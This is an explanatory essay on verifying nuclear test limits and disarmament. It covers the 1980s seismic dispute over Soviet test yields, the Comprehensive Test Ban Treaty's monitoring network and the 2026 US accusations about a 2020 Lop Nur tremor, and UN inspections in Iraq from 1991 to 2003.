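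American analysts estimated the size of a Soviet test by measuring the strength of the tremor, correcting for the rock at the test site, and converting the result into kilotons.

They usually measured the P wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the body of the Earth and arrives first. Its magnitude is

magnitude = log(*A*/*T*) + *B*

Here *A* is the size of the ground's movement in nanometres, *T* is the length of one cycle of the wave in seconds, and *B* corrects for the distance from the explosion. Because the scale is logarithmic, each one-unit increase means a wave ten times as large.

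To convert magnitude into yield, analysts needed explosions of known yield, which were mostly American tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the wave strongly. An explosion at Semipalatinsk therefore registers about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units higher than one of the same yield in Nevada.

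The American government kept its constants for P waves secret, but the Office of Technology Assessment published a Nevada formula for another type of wave, called Lg:

magnitude = 3.943 + 1.124 log *Y* − 0.0829 (log *Y*)²

*Y* is the yield in kilotons. Lg waves travel through the crust and largely miss the hot rock, so this formula does not need the same correction. It shows roughly how magnitude grows with yield and can stand in for the secret formula.

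The formula gives a magnitude of about 6.00 for a 150-kiloton test in Nevada. If the same explosion at Semipalatinsk produces a magnitude 0.35 higher, putting 6.35 into the Nevada formula gives about 460 kilotons, three times the true yield. The seismic wave is only 2.2 times as large, but near this size its amplitude increases more slowly than the yield. An offset of 0.3 would give about 390 kilotons, and an offset of 0.4 about 540.

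Analysts therefore subtract a correction before using the formula. The table shows what they would conclude about a lawful 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk if the true offset is 0.35.

| Correction subtracted | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| None | about 460 kilotons |
| 0.15 | about 280 kilotons |
| 0.25 | about 200 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | about 110 kilotons |

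An error of 0.1 in the correction can make an honest state look like a serious violator. If analysts subtract 0.1 too much, a test of about 200 kilotons looks like one of 150, so the error can also hide cheating.

### The accusation

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit. One reason was that several tests at Semipalatinsk had produced much larger seismic magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. Another was that the largest explosions there had grown about two years after the treaty was signed, which suggested to some analysts that the Soviet Union had first kept to the limit and then exceeded it.

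Seismologists outside the government disputed both points. Physics Today's *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* lists a report on the regional difference that Jack Evernden, a government geophysicist, submitted to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1977, ten years before the accusation. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and colleagues recalculated the yields of the six largest explosions at the Kazakhstan site between 1976 and 1986. Using P waves and a correction of 0.35, they estimated yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of about 153. Adding surface waves, where they had them, lowered the highest estimate to 161 and the average to 150. Sykes concluded in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987) that the Soviet Union had complied.

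With a correction of 0.25 instead of 0.35, the average yield estimated from P waves would be a little over 200 kilotons. Sykes and his colleagues chose 0.35 to make the P-wave estimates agree with those from surface waves, which mostly avoid the hot rock under Nevada. Measurements of heat flow and of other seismic waves also indicated that the rock there was hot.

The growth of the largest tests had other possible explanations. A similar pattern had appeared at the site in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic.

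The Office of Technology Assessment mostly agreed with the seismologists. It found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. This would be expected if both countries often tested close to the limit, because estimates for about half of the tests at exactly 150 kilotons should be slightly above it.

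Sykes, who had taken one side in the dispute, sat on the report's advisory panel, but so did staff of the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories. Livermore's statistical studies had found the Soviet tests consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. That finding is probably the strongest evidence against the accusation, because Livermore designed nuclear weapons and had little to gain from clearing the Soviet Union.

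The accusers still had reason to be cautious. Nobody had yet measured a Soviet test on site, and most of the evidence for the correction was indirect. Government panels of seismologists had repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and each increase lowered the estimated size of past Soviet tests. An official who distrusted Moscow might reasonably have wondered whether the increases would continue.

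### What a factor of two means

Much of the argument in Congress was about uncertainty. The Defense Department told two Senate committees in early 1987 that its seismic estimates had an uncertainty of a factor of two. By convention, this means there is a 95 per cent chance that the true yield is between half and twice the estimate. For an estimate of 150 kilotons, the range is 75 to 300 kilotons.

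The department explained that such a test "may have, with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. The chance that two such tests would both measure that low was about 1 in 1,600, and the chance for three was about 1 in 64,000. The department's wording therefore wrongly suggests that the Soviet Union could probably test at twice the limit without being caught.

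The last two figures are too reassuring because they assume that each test has its own independent error. An error in the correction for the rock would affect every test in the same direction, and the Office of Technology Assessment said that most of the uncertainty at Semipalatinsk was of this kind. Its better argument was that a cheating country could exploit such an error only if it knew that the Americans were underestimating its tests. Senator Daniel Moynihan pointed out at one hearing that a country without this knowledge might aim for 300 kilotons and have its test measured at 450.

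The uncertainty could also make an honest state appear to be in violation. If a country tests 20 devices at exactly 150 kilotons and the estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will be estimated at 225 or more. The Office of Technology Assessment compared an estimate of 160 to a police radar reading of 58.7 miles an hour where the limit is 55, for which few officers would give a ticket. It thought that only an estimate of about 180 to 190 would show a likely violation. An accusation therefore required an estimate well above the legal limit, and a state could occasionally test a little over 150 kilotons without much risk.

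### The experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with measurements at the test site. Its preferred method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave. The administration gave the method an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, so an estimate of 150 kilotons had a range of about 115 to 195 kilotons.

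Measuring a test's yield with cables requires foreign staff and equipment at the test site each time, and it can't detect a secret test elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could become equally accurate if the United States and the Soviet Union first calibrated the test sites. Cable measurements of a few explosions would show how strong a tremor a known yield produces, and after that distant seismometers would be enough.

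In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's test site. The agreement brought American seismologists to Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union set off chemical explosions of known size so that they could see how the local rock carried seismic waves. In July 1987 the Soviet Union proposed that each government measure one of the other's nuclear tests, using both cables and seismometers.

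In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured the yield of an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. American analysts then had both a direct yield measurement and a seismic record of the same Soviet test. This calibration also helped them estimate the yields of earlier tests, since the rock had not changed. The Office of Technology Assessment had mentioned the argument that a government that had broken the limit would not have offered such a calibration, though a new leadership might have cared less about its predecessors' tests. A single explosion calibrates only the ground around it, so areas of the site with different rock would need their own.

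In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on new protocols for checking compliance with the treaties. According to the Arms Control Association, the protocols provided for cable measurements, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections. FAS records that the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after the 1974 summit. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier.

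### The threshold and the distrust

The dispute arose because the treaty limited the size of underground tests. Under a complete ban, nobody would have needed to know whether an explosion was 150 kilotons or 160, and the correction for Nevada's hot rock would have mattered much less. A complete ban has a different weakness, because very small explosions are hard to identify.

The threshold does not explain why the quarrel lasted so long. The 1974 treaty required each country to hand over geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The Senate did not consent to ratify, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, so the United States was refusing the treaty for lack of data that the treaty would have supplied. The Senate had some excuse, since the treaty gave no independent way to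 check the yields that the Soviet Union reported. The two governments could have solved that problem earlier. They went a long way towards solving it in 1988, when each measured an explosion at the other's test site.

The standard for adequate measurement also became stricter. In 1974 American officials accepted an uncertainty of a factor of two at a 90 per cent confidence level, which is about 2.5 at the level used later. In the 1980s the administration asked for a factor of 1.3, and many people suspected that it chose this figure because its preferred cable method could achieve it. The administration said that the United States needed to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, so doubts about measurement suited its policy.

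Van der Vink and Paine go further, arguing that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties to protect continued testing. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so he was defending his own work. Still, the Defense Department's explanation of a factor of two supports part of the charge, whether the distortion was deliberate or careless.

Distrust probably contributed more to the quarrel than the threshold did. American analysts saw similar readings from both countries but suspected only the Soviet Union of cheating, though they had more reason to suspect it because they knew the true yields of their own tests. A rule that did not depend on a measurement would have left less room for suspicion. Even calibrated instruments would have left an uncertainty of about 30 per cent either way, enough for a suspicious government to keep questioning tests near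 the limit.

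## The complete nuclear test ban, 1996 to 2026

In September 1996 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3. It prohibits nuclear explosions of every size, including the underground ones that the 1963 agreement had left out. As of 2026 the treaty has not entered into force.

The argument that a complete ban is easier to verify applies the 1946 reasoning about uranium mines to explosions. Any nuclear explosion violates a complete ban, so analysts only have to establish that an explosion was nuclear, without measuring its size as they did under the 150-kiloton limit.

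North Korea's largest test, in September 2017, shows how much argument this avoids. Published estimates of its size ran from about 50 kilotons to about 250. Under a 150-kiloton limit, governments could have quarrelled for years over whether it was too big, but hardly anyone doubted that it was a nuclear explosion. (North Korea has not signed the treaty, so the test did not breach it.)

The table compares the two rules for tests of different sizes. The monitoring network's stated detection level is about 500 tonnes.

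| Size of the test | Under a 150-kiloton limit | Under a complete ban |
|---|---|---|
| 300 kilotons | Violation, if the accuser can show that it was well over the limit | Violation |
| 150 kilotons | Lawful, though some estimates will put it over | Violation |
| 10 kilotons | Lawful | Violation |
| 300 tonnes | Lawful | Violation, but the network may not identify it |
| A few kilograms | Lawful | Violation on the usual reading, and practically invisible from a distance |

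### Zero yield

Article I, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The second phrase covers explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. A device that digs a canal is hard to distinguish from a bomb, so an exemption for canals would have made it necessary again to judge the purpose of an explosion.

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The Clinton administration told the Senate in 1997 that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. A definition precise enough to apply would have had to set a minimum release of energy. This would have created a new threshold, and states could have experimented just below it while others tried to measure how far below it they were.

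Some of the nuclear powers wanted an exemption. Britain and France proposed allowing "safety tests", small explosions to check that a warhead will not go off by accident, but withdrew the proposal in 1995, according to *Unfinished Business*, UNIDIR's history of the negotiations. That August, France and the United States committed to a ban with no exemption for small explosions, which became known as zero yield. On 23 October, after a summit with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, President Clinton announced that Russia had also agreed to seek a zero-yield ban, according to FAS's *The Status of Negotiations*. Schelling's argument about poison gas fits this outcome quite well. The powers disagreed about how small an explosion was harmless, and zero was the obvious point for them to agree on.

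Zero yield does not mean that no atom may split. In a chain reaction, each split atom releases neutrons that may split others. If each fission causes *k* further fissions on average, then after *n* steps the number of fissions per step has changed by a factor of

*k*ⁿ

With *k* at 0.9, fifty steps leave about 0.5 per cent of the original number, and the reaction dies out. With *k* at 1.1, fifty steps multiply the original number by about 117. The United States reads the treaty as allowing a country to squeeze plutonium with ordinary explosives as long as *k* stays below 1 (a subcritical experiment), but not to let it rise above 1 (a supercritical one).

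This line is very precise in physical terms, but the experiment may take place inside a closed vessel in a tunnel, where nobody outside can observe *k*.

The line is also missing from the treaty's text. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news outlet, objected that the State Department had to support its zero-yield reading with old quotations from diplomats. The objection is fair about the text, although all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are on record in support of a complete ban. Still, a government that ran tiny supercritical experiments could claim it had not exploded anything, and its accusers would have to argue about what the treaty means as well as the facts.

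### The monitoring network

The CTBTO, the organization in Vienna that is preparing for the treaty's entry into force, runs the International Monitoring System. CTBTO (2026) put the number of certified facilities at 307 in February 2026, out of a planned 337. The stations are of four kinds:

- seismic stations, which record tremors in the ground;
- hydroacoustic stations, which pick up sound in the oceans;
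- infrasound stations, which record very low-frequency sound in the air;
- radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

A large chemical explosion shakes the ground much as a nuclear one does, so the radionuclide stations provide the most direct proof that an explosion was nuclear. But an underground test may leak very little gas, and the wind may take weeks to carry it to a station.

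Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that the network can now detect a 500-tonne explosion anywhere in the world, though its designers aimed only for 1,000 tonnes or more. Five hundred tonnes is about 1/30 of the Hiroshima bomb and 1/300 of the old 150-kiloton limit. Floyd expects the detection threshold to fall further, but said the network will never register explosions with yields near zero because its designers did not build it for that.

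The network detected all six of North Korea's tests. They ranged from the 2006 test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton and a seismic magnitude of about 4.1, to the 2017 test, which had a magnitude of about 6.1. Detecting the first was a good result, since the network was then far from complete.

However, North Korea announced its tests and wanted other governments to notice them, so the six detections are weak evidence that a hidden test would be detected. Seismologists abroad found no trace of two very small tests that India announced on 13 May 1998, although the network had barely begun to operate and India may have overstated their size.

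### Below 500 tonnes

Small nuclear tests are hard to identify partly because small earthquakes are common. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as frequent with each drop of one unit in magnitude, so an analyst who lowers the cut-off from magnitude 4 to 2.75 has about 18 times as many natural tremors to rule out, as well as many more mine blasts. The signals are also weaker, and fewer stations record each one.

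In August 1997, less than a year after Russia signed the treaty, American officials suspected that a small tremor near its Arctic test site was a nuclear test. Further analysis placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site, and it was almost certainly an earthquake. Under a complete ban, officials did not need to determine the size of an explosion, but they still had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and in this case they raised a false alarm.

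A state can also try to muffle a test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, which weakens the tremor. This is called decoupling, and the 500-tonne figure presumably assumes that a state has not done it. A state that does so still risks detection, because it must dig the cavity without attracting attention and then keep the radioactive gas from escaping.

On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off a large chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel to help it recognise decoupled tests. NNSA (2026) reported that the experiment increased American ability to detect low-yield explosions.

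### Claims about Russia

In May 2019 the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to zero yield. The next year the State Department concluded in its compliance report that Russia had carried out experiments with some nuclear yield, though it could not confirm any in 2019. The department also expressed concern about activity at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that the department had offered little evidence.

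The department repeated the claim about Russia in April 2025, and a senior American official repeated it in February 2026. Russia denies it. The alleged experiments would have been far too small for the network to detect, so the evidence must come from intelligence that the United States has not published. Outsiders cannot tell whether Russia ran the experiments, or whether it reads its promise more loosely than the United States does.

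### The tremor of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secret nuclear tests. He said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, had used decoupling to hide them, and had conducted a test on 22 June 2020. The Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026) reproduces his speech, which also quoted Iklé's 1961 article on what follows detection.

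The CTBTO replied the same day that its stations had detected nothing on the date in question with the characteristics of a nuclear test. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, then said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, which he placed at Lop Nur and called a probable explosion. He said it did not look like an earthquake or mining.

On 17 February, CTBTO confirmed in a second statement that its network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne level, so the organization could not determine their cause with confidence. Its published coordinates put them about 60 kilometres apart, although position estimates for such weak events can be far off. The second statement is compatible with the first, which reported no sign of a nuclear test.

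In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Kitov (2026) listed three possibilities: a test too small for the network to detect, a test that the analysts in Vienna missed, or no test at all. China called the American charge entirely unfounded. According to *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), it did not comment on the tremors.

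Washington may have better evidence than it has published, and Yeaw said that more would be coming. But there are reasons for doubt. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out that the State Department's April 2025 report, published almost five years after the alleged test, did not mention Chinese testing. The officials who made the accusation also used it to justify American tests. The public evidence is a tremor that could have been an explosion, which is not enough to prove a violation.

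In the 1980s the American and Soviet governments argued about the size of explosions that both agreed had happened. Under a complete ban, all of those explosions would have been violations, leaving very little to argue about. The 2026 dispute is over whether an explosion happened at all, and the United States could make its charge without estimating the size.

A complete ban leaves far fewer doubtful cases, and they involve much smaller explosions, but they may be harder to settle. The joint measurements of 1988 helped settle the quarrel over older Soviet tests. A new measurement at Lop Nur might show how a small explosion there would register in Kazakhstan, but it could not prove what happened in June 2020.

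### Inspections that nobody can request

Under the treaty, states first ask each other for explanations in doubtful cases. If that fails, the treaty's governing body can send an international team to the site. Neither step is available until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Of these, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

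These gaps matter more than the number of parties, which reached 179 with Tonga's ratification in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The CTBTO has therefore only been able to rehearse inspections. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, staged a mock inspection in Namibia, with some playing the inspectors and others the inspected state.

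An inspection also has to come quickly, because the radioactive gases that a test can release decay. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons strike calcium in the rock, has a half-life of about 35 days, so less than a thousandth is left after a year. By the time DiNanno made his accusation, both gases would have vanished from Lop Nur. Debris would remain deep underground, but inspectors would need to know where to drill.

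The United States is accusing China of a breach that the treaty's inspectors might have been able to check, but it is not helping to make those inspections possible. In 2025 it cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty and explained that it was not pursuing ratification. The Senate was in a similar position over the 1974 treaty. China has not ratified the complete test ban either, so it cannot use an inspection to clear its name.

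Governments could take some steps without the treaty. The United States has asked for seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those it allows near its own site in Nevada, according to the Star Tribune. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira suggest talks among the nuclear powers about activity at their former test sites. Closer stations would probably help more than any change in the rule's wording, because they would leave fewer small events unexplained.

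### Whether testing will resume

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that some people thought Trump meant missiles. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said that the tests would not involve nuclear detonations.

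Officials have since sounded more willing to test. In February 2026 Yeaw said that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). In March DiNanno said that the government was still assessing the matter. In August Yeaw argued that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing, according to Salem's *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (2026). Iklé would call resumed testing restoration, because the United States would be matching what it believes its rivals are doing. It would also respond to a violation that the government has not proved in public.

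Yeaw argues that a country that keeps strictly to zero while its rivals run small tests is at "an intolerable disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2026). The size of the disadvantage depends on what a state can learn from a test too small for the network to identify. The United States can draw on the results of the 1,054 nuclear tests it conducted before it stopped in 1992. China stopped at 45, so it might well learn more than the United States would from a test of a few hundred tons. That makes secret Chinese tests more worrying, but it also makes an American return to testing a poor remedy, because China could then test openly and at higher yields. Floyd expects that if one large nuclear power resumed testing, others would probably follow.

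By October 2026 the US government had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive nuclear testing, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The next month Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

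## Weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and the IAEA regularly inspected its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In 1991, after Iraq lost the war over Kuwait, inspectors discovered that it had spent most of the previous decade secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb.

### A programme beside the inspected site

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, traces the growth of Iraq's nuclear programme in *Nuclear* (2004), a chapter of its report. Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in June 1981, and in January 1982 Iraq set up an office to study uranium enrichment. In 1987 it began building a large plant at Tarmiya to separate uranium with magnets, a method the Manhattan Project had used. German engineers brought centrifuge designs in 1988. By early 1991 the programme employed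 several thousand people, but it had enriched only micrograms of uranium and had a single centrifuge working on a test stand.

Iraq also planned to use material that inspectors were watching. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to take the safeguarded fuel from its research reactors, enrich some of it further in 50 centrifuges and make one bomb. It never got the centrifuges working together. The plan depended on a secret enrichment plant, as misusing denatured fuel would have in 1946.

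The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed Iraq to own an enrichment plant. Under the IAEA's rules at the time, a state had to describe a new plant only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it, so Iraq could build much of a plant in secret without clearly breaching the rules. The 1946 plan would have made building the plant a violation, but somebody would still have had to find it. In the 1991 war the United States and its allies bombed most of Iraq's important nuclear sites, but they did not know about the centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya.

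Iraq kept hiding the programme after its defeat, although inspectors then had far wider powers, including the right to go anywhere in the country. It left the secret work out of its declaration in April 1991. The next month Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran the weapons programmes, ordered his staff to collect and hide the incriminating documents and equipment. Iraq admitted to the magnetic plant only after IAEA inspectors seized parts of it that summer. After Kamil defected in August 1995, Iraq became more open and handed over a large collection of documents. Inspectors had needed four years and Kamil's defection to get a fairly full account of the programme.

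### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA had always had the right to request special inspections outside declared sites, but had not used it to search for hidden plants. In February 1992 its board reaffirmed the right and asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a further agreement that each state may make with the IAEA.

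A state that accepts the protocol has to declare much more, including its uranium mines, the factories that make centrifuge parts, and enrichment research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit such places, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect traces of uranium.

The protocol, like the tags on permitted missiles, recovers part of the advantage of a ban, because an undeclared centrifuge workshop breaks the rules whatever its purpose. However, the protocol is voluntary, and a state that plans to cheat has a reason not to sign. Inspectors also have to suspect a workshop before they can ask to see it.

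### The rules for Iraq

The UN Security Council imposed much stricter rules on Iraq. *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted in April, required Iraq to give up all chemical and biological weapons, all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and everything related to nuclear weapons. In August, after that summer's discoveries, *Resolution 707* (1991) demanded that Iraq halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. Sanctions on Iraqi exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required.

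According to *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the IAEA's January 2003 report to the UN Security Council, inspectors had largely destroyed or disabled Iraq's nuclear weapons facilities by the end of 1992 and had removed its plutonium and highly enriched uranium by early 1994. They left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. For the next four years the IAEA studied satellite images but could not tell whether Iraq was complying.

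In November 2002 the Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and demanded its active cooperation. Inspectors returned that month. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, handled nuclear matters. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, led UNMOVIC, the UN commission responsible for inspecting Iraq's missile, chemical and biological weapons programs.

By then Iraq was under both kinds of rule.

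| Obligation | What an accuser has to show | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| No missiles with a range above 150 km | How far the missile can fly | Bright line, but range needs tests or calculations |
| No chemical or biological weapons | That Iraq has some | Bright line |
| No nuclear activity except the use of isotopes | That the activity is taking place | Bright line |
| Full disclosure of past programmes | That something is missing from the account | Depends on judging how complete the account is |
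| Immediate, unconditional and active cooperation | That Iraq is slow, grudging or passive | Standard |

### The al-Samoud 2

The al-Samoud 2 was a liquid-fuelled missile that Iraq began supplying to its army in December 2001. A year later Iraq told the UN that the missile had flown beyond the 150-kilometre limit in at least 13 tests. Blix stopped the flights and convened a panel of experts, who calculated in February 2003 that the missile's range exceeded the limit.

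The panel had to calculate range because it depends partly on what a missile carries. A missile that is lawful with a heavy warhead may be unlawful with a lighter one. The Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) describes how engineers had cut the warhead of an earlier al-Samoud from 300 kilograms to between 200 and 250 so that it would reach 150 kilometres.

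Inspectors had already tried to avoid this problem. In 1994 Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN inspectors at the time, told Iraq that the missile could be no more than 600 millimetres wide, because a short-range missile did not need a wider body. The al-Samoud 2 was 760 millimetres wide. Iraqi engineers said the extra width made the missile more stable, while the Iraq Survey Group thought the engineers probably wanted room for more fuel. An inspector could check the width limit with a tape measure, without having to decide which explanation was right.

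Iraq first argued that the missile was lawful, then agreed to destroy it. Destruction began on 1 March. On 7 March, Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Council that Iraq had destroyed 34 missiles, including 4 training missiles, and called this the first substantial disarmament since the mid-1990s. Iraq had destroyed 72 by the time inspectors left in mid-March. That was probably well over half, since DW's *Iraq Complies with U.N. by Destroying Missiles* (2003) gave a UN estimate of 100 to 120 in all.

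The 150-kilometre limit was less effective against other work. Blix's staff were still examining a second missile, the al-Fatah, which had also exceeded that range in tests. The Iraq Survey Group later found designs for ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, none of which had gone into production. Iraq had left this work out of its declaration, and its officials had destroyed documents to keep them from the inspectors.

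The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that the permission to build short-range missiles had let Iraq keep its engineers employed and its factories running, so that it was ready to build longer-range missiles again. Iraq imported at least 380 engines, which seemed far more than the al-Samoud 2 needed. A ban on all ballistic missiles would have made any such engine suspicious. But it would also have taken a conventional weapon from a country that feared Iran, presumably giving Iraq more reason to cheat.

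### Anthrax, VX and a decision to disarm

Iraq had made anthrax and VX, a nerve agent, before the 1991 war. It said it had destroyed them that summer, but no inspectors were present. Blix listed the quantities among 30 unresolved issues, according to UN News (2003).

Any amount of VX would have violated the ban, but inspectors found none, and the dispute was over what might be left. They faced the same problem as inspectors who check a plant's plutonium accounts, but with worse records. Suppose a state made between 8,000 and 10,000 litres of anthrax and poured away between 7,000 and 9,000. It could have anywhere from zero to 3,000 litres left. Iraq offered to measure the traces at the dump site, but Blix warned that the results would be open to interpretation and that inspectors would still need to establish how much Iraq had made.

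Documents or witnesses might have settled the matter. Iraq had supplied few new documents, and Blix pointed out that a government that could name the people who carried out the destruction must surely have kept records of it. UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews, and 10 had agreed to its terms, 7 of them in the previous week.

After Blix spoke on 7 March, some Council members asked for more time and stronger inspections, while others insisted that Iraq had not made a "strategic decision" to comply, according to a United Nations press release (2003). Inspectors cannot observe such a decision, so governments had to infer it from Iraq's behaviour, which they could interpret in opposite ways. A government that hands over papers in March may have decided to cooperate, or it may be trying to delay an invasion.

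Blix carefully applied Resolution 1441's standard of immediate, unconditional and active cooperation. He said Iraq had sometimes tried to attach conditions, for example on surveillance flights, but had not persisted. He judged Iraq's recent initiatives active but not immediate, because they came three or four months after the resolution. His verdict was fair, but the Council could not determine from it whether the breach was serious enough for war.

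The Iraq Survey Group thought Iraq had obstructed inspectors in the 1990s partly because it feared inspections would reveal its weakness to Iran. The Soviet Union may have had a similar reason to refuse aerial surveys in the 1940s. The survey group also found an Iraqi document that accounted by serial number for all 819 Scud missiles bought from the Soviet Union. Iraq reportedly never gave the document to the UN, although it would have helped Iraq's case.

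### Rocket or centrifuge

In 2001 the United States learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, each 81 millimetres wide and 900 millimetres long. A centrifuge needs a strong, precisely made tube, called a rotor, that can spin extremely fast. The body of a small artillery rocket is also a strong tube, and Iraq said it wanted the tubes for rockets.

American analysts disagreed about the purpose of Iraq's aluminum tubes. According to a book passage quoted in National Review, all the intelligence agencies thought the tubes could be modified into centrifuge rotors, but only some analysts, including the CIA's, believed that this was their purpose. An Iraqi agent had claimed that the tubes were for racing cars in Lebanon. The lie looked suspicious, but Iraq was under sanctions and needed a cover story even for rocket parts. Albright (2003) recalled in *Iraq's Aluminum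 Tubes* that President George W. Bush and senior officials widely described the tubes as key centrifuge parts before the war.

The analysts who suspected centrifuges had a reasonable argument, because the tubes seemed too precise for a cheap rocket. The Iraq Survey Group later traced the precision to an Iraqi committee that met in 2000 to make the rocket more accurate. To make the rockets weigh nearly the same, the committee cut the permitted variation in each tube's weight from 150 grams to 30. It also wanted careful packing, because tubes bought in the 1980s had corroded outdoors. The explanation was not perfect, because Iraq began making its own tubes to a looser standard in 2002, so perhaps it never needed such precise ones.

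Resolution 707 already prohibited all enrichment in Iraq, so a total ban on centrifuges would not have settled the dispute over the tubes. The existing ban meant that Iraq could not claim it wanted centrifuges to make fuel for power stations, but inspectors still had to find out whether the tubes were centrifuge parts.

The Council had in effect banned the tubes themselves. ElBaradei told it in January that the tubes appeared to fit Iraq's explanation, but that trying to buy them was "prohibited under Security Council resolution 687". The attempt was therefore a breach whatever the tubes were for, but it was almost no help in judging whether Iraq was building a bomb. A ban that covers components makes violations easy to prove, but many will be minor, and governments then have to judge which ones matter.

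To find out what the tubes were for, IAEA inspectors in Iraq took samples, visited the rocket factories, interviewed the engineers, and read the design papers and committee minutes. On 7 March the IAEA reported that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. It also reported that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger were not authentic. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, ElBaradei had no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which could question Iraqi scientists after the government had fallen, reached the same conclusion.

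### Compliance and war

ElBaradei expected to give the Council a thorough assessment soon. Blix said that the remaining disarmament tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". The United States and Britain wanted Iraq to prove by 17 March that it was disarming, according to Dawn's *Six more missiles destroyed* (2003). Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that the destroyed missiles were only the tip of the iceberg, and cited UNMOVIC's own list of unresolved issues as evidence of deceit. Blix had meant the list partly to show Iraq how to resolve them. Blix presented his programme of further work on 19 March, and the invasion began within a day.

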